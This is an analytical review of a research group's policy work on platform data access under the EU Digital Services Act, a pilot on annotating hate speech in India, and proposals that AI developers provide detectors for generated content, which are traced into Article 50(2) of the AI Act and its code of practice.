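Meanwhile, other kinds of voluntary access were shrinking. Tech Policy Press' *In Critical Condition* describes platforms restricting their data or making it prohibitively expensive. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), passed in 2022, required platforms and search engines with at least 45 million users in the EU to provide access.

*Finally, Access* (Ohme and Seiling, 2026) explains that Article 40 of the act gives researchers two routes to platform data, both only for studying "systemic risks" such as threats to fundamental rights. One covers data that is already public. The other lets vetted researchers request internal data, including records of what users saw and how the platform moderated it. These researchers apply to a national regulator, so the platform no longer decides who gets access.

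Knott and colleagues noted that the draft law gave regulators access to data from tests of recommender systems but did not let them request a particular test. They thought that another duty, to assess risks, might be broad enough to allow such requests. Their 2024 policy brief addressed the detailed rules for researchers, which the European Commission was then drafting. They wanted researchers to have access to the methods available only inside companies, as well as the data. The group considers the A/B test the most important of these methods.

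The final text of Article 40 still refers to data. Records of a finished experiment are data, so the group's earlier plan to use old A/B tests may be the most practical option. Researchers could study only the versions the company had chosen to compare, and they would have to know that the test existed.

The detailed rules took effect on 29 October 2025 and opened the route to internal data. In 2026 the main dispute is over how much data researchers can request. They must show that the data is necessary for their research, which is hard to do for records they have never seen. *Seeing in the dark* (2026) therefore argues for a broad reading of Article 40 that includes system-level data, which covers how a whole platform operates and not only what individual users do. Companies have previously refused researchers on grounds of privacy or confidentiality. The Commission has had to enforce access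 even to public data, and in December 2025 it fined X (formerly Twitter) €120 million, partly for obstructing that access.

### The Social Data Science Alliance

Members of the GPAI project have since helped to set up the Social Data Science Alliance. According to Chakraborti's Oxford profile, he co-founded this venture to help businesses comply with the DSA. *What scientific research programme does DSA Article 40 enable?*, a seminar abstract by Knott, Grabowicz and colleagues, instead describes it as a "new grouping of researchers" that helps to coordinate studies under Article 40, and mentions no work for businesses.

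The undated abstract says only that the Alliance began "earlier this year", probably 2025, since the working paper on its first project, *What are the important research questions to ask about VLOPs* (2025), came out that December. ("VLOPs" are very large online platforms.) Chakraborti is not among the abstract's six authors, five of whom worked on the GPAI project. Researchers from universities in Wellington, Dublin, Otago and Tokyo wrote the working paper. This doesn't rule out his being a co-founder, but others appear to have done most of the Alliance's research.

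The DSA requires vetted researchers to be independent of commercial interests. If the Alliance both advises companies for pay and requests data from platforms, it would have to keep the two activities well apart.

For its first project, the Alliance asked its members what they would most like to study under Article 40. It had 79 individual members and five supporting organisations at the time of the abstract, and they suggested well over a hundred questions. Knott and colleagues sorted these into questions about how platforms build their algorithms, how they monitor the effects, and how executives decide what to change. Many of the answers depend on how a platform defines terms such as "young adult" or "dangerous speech", so Knott and colleagues ask whether platforms should publish these definitions in the data catalogues that the new rules require.

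### A pilot on political hate speech in India

Article 40 covers only risks in the EU, so it would not help researchers study Indian users. The group's project in India needed no company's permission, because the team collected the posts and recruited the annotators itself. The project concerned content moderation, the other main use of algorithms on these platforms. Each company trains its own classifier to find harmful posts, using private examples and its own definitions. In the 2024 report on the project, Chakraborti and colleagues propose that all platforms in a region should share one training set, labelled by a representative sample of the public. Outsiders could then see the training data and compare the classifiers on the same test.

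Annotators choose whether a platform should remove a post, downrank it (show it to fewer people), leave it alone or uprank it, rather than whether it counts as hate speech. Each choice makes them weigh free speech against harm. A classifier could also learn how divided people are about a post, so that a platform could be more lenient where opinion is split. Platforms would still have to remove content where the law requires it.

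The work began in 2023 with ten annotators and about 1,000 tweets from Indian election campaigns. In 2024, 17 people labelled 333 more. They judged 15 of these unclassifiable and agreed unanimously on only 39. On 109, they disagreed as widely as possible, with at least one person wanting to remove the post and another wanting to promote it. Memes produced this split more often, with 20 annotators disagreeing as widely on 207 of 355. With so many annotators, though, one unusual opinion is enough to cause such a split.

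The team then trained three language models on 7,553 tweets from HASOC, a public collection of hateful and offensive posts, and fine-tuned them on 80% of its own tweets. It tested them on the remaining 20%, first with all four labels and then with two, formed by merging "remove" with "downrank" and "leave alone" with "uprank".

| Model | Accuracy on HASOC | Four labels | Two labels |
|---|---|---|---|
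| RoBERTa | 86.0% | 78.4% | 81.5% |
| ALBERT | 88.7% | 74.1% | 78.6% |
| DistilBERT | 86.0% | 72.4% | 77.6% |

Chakraborti and colleagues call the results promising for so little data. But they do not report how well a model would do by always choosing the most common label, so it is hard to tell how much the models learned. Even if the team used all 1,340 of its tweets, the test set had only about 268, which gives a margin of error of about five percentage points for RoBERTa. Some of the other scores look wrong. For example, RoBERTa's two-label F1 score is 0.85, but an F1 score cannot be higher than the average of precision and recall, which is 0.83 here. Since accuracy counts one label per post as correct, these tests do not show whether a classifier can learn how divided people are.

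A platform that downranks a post also has to decide by how much. For this, 25 annotators looked at pairs of tweets and chose the more hateful one in each. The team turned their choices into a scale with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each tweet i a strength θᵢ and assumes that

P(i is chosen over j) = θᵢ / (θᵢ + θⱼ).

It then finds the strengths that make the annotators' actual choices most likely. Suppose 20 of the 25 choose tweet A over B, and 15 choose B over C. A's strength is then 4 times B's, and B's is 1.5 times C's, so A's is 6 times C's. The model predicts that 6/7 of people, or 86%, would choose A over C, even though nobody compared the two. Taking logarithms turns these ratios into distances on a scale.

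This works only if comparisons link the tweets together. The team tested one set of ten tweets in all 45 possible pairs, and the resulting scale had a correlation of 0.64 with the labels from the earlier exercise. That is encouraging, but with ten tweets it falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. For the larger set, the team drew 245 random pairs from over 1,000 tweets. Most tweets appeared in only one or a few pairs, too few to place them on a common scale, and the correlation was 0.02. A Bayesian version of the model reached 0.92, but it started from the earlier labels, so, as the team acknowledges, a high correlation with them was expected.

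The annotators were not a representative sample of India, and the paper presents the study only as a trial of the method. Of the 17 people who labelled tweets in 2024, 12 were men, 10 were from West Bengal, none was over 50, and all were graduates or students. The paper calls for a larger study of tweets and more pilot work on memes. But even a larger, perfectly representative panel would leave Muslims heavily outnumbered in decisions about posts that attack them. Two of the 17 were Muslim, which is close to the Muslim share of India's population.

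## Requiring a detector for every public generative AI model

In 2023 the GPAI group turned from how platforms spread content to the AI models that generate it. That July, Knott and colleagues published a report on foundation models that generate text, images or other media. Foundation models are general-purpose AI models trained on very broad data. The report proposed that a developer should have to demonstrate a reliable detector, a tool that estimates whether AI generated all or part of an item, before releasing a new model. The public could then use the detector free of charge. The report limited this rule to models that advance the state of the art. In a journal article that October, Chakraborti and his eleven co-authors extended it to every foundation model intended for public use.

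The report identified GPT-2 as a partial precedent. OpenAI released this early language model in stages during 2019 while studying the risks with outside partners. Classifiers detected GPT-2's writing with about 95% accuracy in passages of around 200 words, but accuracy fell as low as 74% for versions tuned to a particular subject. OpenAI never made detection a formal condition of release, and it did not repeat the staged process for later models.

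### Why the duty would fall on developers

The argument begins with the fact that people judge content differently when they know its origin. A teacher reading an essay wants to know how much the student has learned, and an employer reading a contractor's report wants to know how carefully someone checked it. A moderator wants to know whether a post belongs to a mass-produced campaign. The argument does not depend on AI content being worse than human work.

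In July the group argued that people have a general right to know whether content comes from a person or a machine. By October, Knott and colleagues had also made a more modest argument based on food labelling. Shoppers have no universal right to know what is in their food, but their needs in particular cases justify particular rules. This argument is easier to defend, but it justifies fewer requirements, since a teacher's need to check essays does not by itself justify a detector for every image generator.

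Generative models learn to imitate human content, so the patterns that distinguish their output fade as they improve. The group concluded that reliable detection would need support built into the generator, such as hidden marks in its output. Only the developer can add this, so the law should make the developer responsible. Rules requiring users to label the AI content they share are useful, but people who want to deceive will ignore them.

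Developers also have a commercial reason not to act alone. *AI content detection in the emerging information ecosystem* (Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2024) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had had a detector for ChatGPT's text for two years without releasing it, and that it was 99.9% effective on long enough passages. In a survey, nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it supported reliable detection and a rival did not. A law that applied to every company would remove this disadvantage.

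The claim that detection needs the generator's help is the most disputed part of the argument. Pangram's *When Will AI Become Undetectable?* (2026) argues that detection can work without it, because a language model is in effect a single author whose training to be helpful and clear limits its choices and keeps its style recognisable. Pangram sells a detector, so it has an interest in this conclusion. In tests by its own researchers, its detector caught all unaltered AI text and 94% of text that "humanizer" software had rewritten to avoid detection. A rival, GPTZero, caught 96% of the unaltered text and 35% of the rewritten text. Detection without the generator's help has therefore lasted better than the group expected, at least for text, but detectors vary greatly in how well they catch rewritten text.

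### Watermarks, statistical detection and logging

A watermark is a hidden pattern that a generator puts in its output so that a detector can recognise it. Kirchenbauer and colleagues published a method for text in 2023 in which the generator uses the preceding word to divide its vocabulary into "green" and "red" words and favours the green ones. Readers don't notice the pattern, but a detector that has the rule can count the green words.

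If half the vocabulary is green, a person will use about 100 green words in a 200-word text, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7. A text with 140 green words is more than five standard deviations above that, which would happen by chance less than once in ten million texts. In a 20-word text, the same proportion is 14 green words, which would happen by chance about 6% of the time, so no watermark can reliably identify a very short text.

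Paraphrasing defeats the method, as the same arithmetic shows. If someone replaces 150 of the 200 words, the 50 that remain include about 35 green ones and the new words add about 75, for a total of 110. About 9% of human texts would have at least that many green words. Images are easier to watermark than text.

Statistical detection relies on differences between human and AI text that nobody put there deliberately. DetectGPT, which Mitchell and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes many slightly reworded versions of a text and uses a language model to calculate how probable each one is. Rewording usually makes AI text less probable, because the original wording is wording the generator assigned a high probability, and the effect is weaker for human text. The method needs no help from the developer, but once researchers find such a difference, someone can train a new generator to eliminate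 it.

The logging method compares an item with a private record of everything a generator has produced, much as plagiarism software compares an essay with published work. Krishna and colleagues proposed it in 2023 and found it more resistant to paraphrasing than watermarks. The GPAI group thinks it deserves more attention because the largest AI companies are already expert at searching huge collections of text.

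A company that keeps a log can also use the prompt to decide what to include. For example, it can leave out an essay that a user wrote and only asked the model to tidy. Without such an exception, someone could frame a writer by asking a chatbot to repeat the writer's work. However, a log of everything a chatbot has written for its users is a serious privacy risk.

The group wanted the law to require only that the detector be reliable, without naming any of these methods, because better ones may appear.

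### Which models, and one tool for all of them

The rule would not cover simple spelling checkers, or a model built for one company if its output stays inside that company. It would also exempt the many businesses that build products on someone else's model, because the original developer's detector would still work on their output. Regulators would then have relatively few developers to supervise. The group left open whether the rule should apply to models already in use. It suggested judging models by how realistic their output is rather than by their complexity, since developers can train small models to imitate large ones.

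A teacher who suspects that an essay is AI-generated does not know which model might have written it, so the group envisaged one public tool that would query the detectors of all the common generators and combine their answers. A company, a non-profit organisation or an international regulator could run it. For a short text, the tool would give a probability with a margin of uncertainty, or no answer if the text was too short. For a longer one, it could mark the passages most likely to be AI-generated. It would treat a text with a few scattered AI suggestions as human-written.

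Combining detectors also increases the rate of false positives, a problem the 2023 papers do not discuss. If ten detectors each wrongly flag 1% of human texts, and their errors are independent, at least one will flag almost 10% of human texts (1 − 0.99¹⁰). The combined tool would therefore need a stricter threshold than a detector used alone.

### Evasion, cost and open models

Sadasivan and colleagues had shown in 2023 that paraphrasing software was effective against watermarks, and the group assumed that attackers would eventually find ways around logging too. It therefore proposed that a detector need only be reliable "in the current adversarial context", with the developer responsible for keeping up with new attacks. This makes the rule workable, but a detector could meet the legal standard even when no available method works well.

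The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which independent experts drafted to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act, is similarly cautious about the technology. It says that in most cases no single marking technique is good enough, and that watermarks in ordinary text may be less reliable, even in passages longer than 200 tokens (words or parts of words). It also says that forensic detection, which works without marks, is too immature to meet the Act's standard.

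In Verfassungsblog's *The Problems with "General Purpose AI Detectability"* (2026), Paul Friedl describes a "detection dilemma" in which a detector becomes easier to defeat as more people can use it. A forger can keep altering a fake video and resubmitting it until the detector finds nothing. The July 2023 report suggested limiting how many queries a user can make, which would slow this down, though a determined forger could open more accounts. Friedl would rather consider restricting access to high-stakes users. He also argues that forensic tools may be the only remedy against people who strip out marks or use generators that never add them.

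In response to concerns about cost, the group said that companies could earn advertising revenue from their detectors, smaller firms could build on open-source ones, and governments could fund research. It also considered the burdens of having no detector, such as the hours teachers spend checking essays. Detectors are useful to the companies too, because a model trained indiscriminately on AI output gets worse, an effect known as model collapse.

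Open models are harder to deal with because once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can run a copy and remove the code that adds a watermark. The developer also cannot log what the copy produces. Knott and colleagues replied that most open models are modifications of a few well-known ones, whose licences could require users to keep the detection features. They added that developers could make those features hard to remove, and that regulators would notice any model that became popular. They conceded that state-backed groups and other malicious users would not comply, and left them to ordinary police work.

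### Errors and false accusations

Any detector will miss some AI content and wrongly flag some human work. The probability that flagged content is AI-generated depends on how common AI content is, as well as on the detector. For example, a detector that catches 95% of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 1% of human ones might check 10,000 essays.

| | A tenth are AI-written | One in a hundred is AI-written |
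|---|---|---|
| AI-written essays | 1,000 | 100 |
| Correctly flagged | 950 | 95 |
| Human essays wrongly flagged | 90 | 99 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 9% | 51% |

The detector is equally accurate in both cases, but in the second, a flagged student is slightly more likely to be innocent than guilty. The 2023 article left it to those who interpret the law to set acceptable error rates, and required tests on content that was not in the detector's training data. The 2024 paper gave priority to avoiding false positives, because these damage people's reputations and can restrict their speech. It also called for checks that detectors do not wrongly flag some demographic groups more often than others.

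They suggested that a teacher respond to a flag by asking the student about the work, which is a sensible use of uncertain evidence. This would be much harder for a social media platform. If people write 100 million posts a day and a detector wrongly flags one in a thousand, the platform will mislabel 100,000 posts a day.

### New duties for media companies and a ban on open release

The 2024 paper, by 17 authors including Chakraborti, Russell and Bengio, recommends that news organisations use reliable detectors, once they exist, to check everything they publish, and that they label AI content. It calls this a moral duty and suggests that governments consider making it a legal one. The AI Act waives a similar disclosure duty for text if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The paper recommends keeping the label even then, because a reviewer faced with a large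 volume of AI text may check it only superficially.

The group's recommendations for social media are stronger, since platforms have less reason to protect a reputation for accuracy. Platforms would have to scan all posts, label AI content and report how much they find. The group also suggests that they limit the reach of users who publish AI content in bulk for advertising money, and let users opt out of AI content. Search engines would label or demote sites made by AI, and exclude those that publish large amounts of AI content without disclosing it. When detectors are not working well, media companies would have to tell users that a missing label does not mean a person made the content.

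The group argues that these measures raise fewer free speech problems than ordinary moderation, because a user who posts something an AI wrote from scratch did not express it. This is less convincing when the user agrees with the text and chose to publish it, since people also express themselves by sharing newspaper articles they did not write.

The paper also supports provenance records, which attach signed information about an item's origin and later changes. For example, they can show that a photograph came from a camera, which a detector for AI images cannot do. But the record is often lost when someone copies the file, so the group wants laws to support both provenance records and detectors.

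Its most controversial recommendation is to ban the open release of new "frontier" models, the most capable ones. Open models let people remove detection features and practise evading detectors, so the group expects a ban to help detection considerably. It notes that a 2024 analysis by Kapoor and colleagues was "more equivocal" about the risks of open models.

Such a ban may not be worthwhile. Nobody can recall the models already released, and developers in countries without a ban could keep publishing new ones. Forgers may not need a frontier model either. The group's own point about small models that imitate large ones suggests that a ban based on capability would leave forgers plenty of convincing generators.

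The ban would also prevent researchers outside the largest companies from examining the best models closely, including to test whether their watermarks survive attack. Open release lets small groups adapt models they could not afford to train. Chakraborti's team adapted three older language models in its Indian hate speech study, though the ban would not cover models of that kind. Detection alone is a weak reason for so broad a restriction, and a stronger case would need to cite other dangers of frontier models.

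### Article 50(2) of the AI Act

The EU adopted a rule similar to the group's proposal. Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output in a machine-readable format and make it "detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". The marking must be as effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as is technically feasible, considering cost. Systems that only assist with standard editing are exempt.

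The marking duty took effect on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission. The Digital Omnibus, the 2026 amendment that postponed the duties for high-risk systems, kept that date for new systems. It gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray, so the duty now applies to both. Another law firm, Cobalt, says providers do not have to mark content that was in circulation before August.

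A duty to mark output differs from a duty to supply a public detector. A company could add a watermark that only its own staff can read, which would not help a teacher or voter. A company with a searchable log could offer a public detector without marking anything. Article 50(2) requires output to be detectable but does not specify by whom, or at what price.

The code of practice fills much of this gap. Companies that sign it usually have to add signed metadata and a watermark, and provide a free detector. They may restrict the detector for text watermarks to verified experts, such as journalists and researchers, until the technology improves. Logging, the group's preferred alternative to watermarks, is optional and would not meet the code's standard by itself.

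| | 2023 proposal | Article 50(2) | Code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks in the output | One possible method | Required | Required, usually in two forms |
| Free public detector | Required | Not mentioned | Required, with exceptions |
| Detector ready before a model's release | Required | Not mentioned | Encouraged for model developers |

The Commission published the final code on 10 June 2026 and, with the EU's AI Board, has since assessed it as adequate. By 18 November, 103 organisations had signed the section on marking and detection, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The code is voluntary (European Commission, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026), and a company can comply with Article 50(2) in another way.

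### The claim of influence

According to Chakraborti's University of Oxford profile, his GPAI work "got reflected in the EU AI Act". The 2024 paper similarly describes the whole group's proposal as "influential in shaping" new rules. The group had access to policymakers. Its October 2023 article thanks officials in the Commission's digital policy department for useful discussions, and Russell and Bengio gave evidence at a US Senate hearing where identifying AI content was a major topic. But the project has acknowledged that a policy's origins are hard to identify.

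The dates make the claim harder to assess. On 14 June 2023, the European Parliament voted for an amendment that called for generative models to be transparent about AI content. GPAI published its report the following month and wrote that the amendment appeared to refer to the kind of mechanism the group wanted. By October, the group was saying that the amendment made "some reference to our proposal". Members of the Parliament may have heard of the idea before publication, but neither paper shows that they did. The Commission's 2021 draft of the Act already required labels on deepfakes, and China had passed a law in 2022 requiring providers to mark AI content.

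The final Act is better evidence of the group's influence. In October 2023 the group had asked legislators to refer to detection explicitly and to put the requirement in the binding articles, and Article 50(2) does both. Recital 133, an explanatory passage, also lists logging among the possible methods, and the group had promoted logging when that method was getting little attention. The group may therefore have influenced the Act, though other advisers could have suggested the same things.

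The link to the code of practice is easier to trace because Pedreschi, who co-led the GPAI project, was a vice-chair of the group that wrote the code's section on marking and detection, according to the University of Pisa's *EU AI Office Names Dino Pedreschi Vice-Chair of Working Group 1*. That section provides for the free detector proposed in the 2023 papers. Chakraborti was not among the code's chairs or vice-chairs. He was one of 16 authors on the July 2023 report and one of 12 on the October article, neither of which specifies his contribution.
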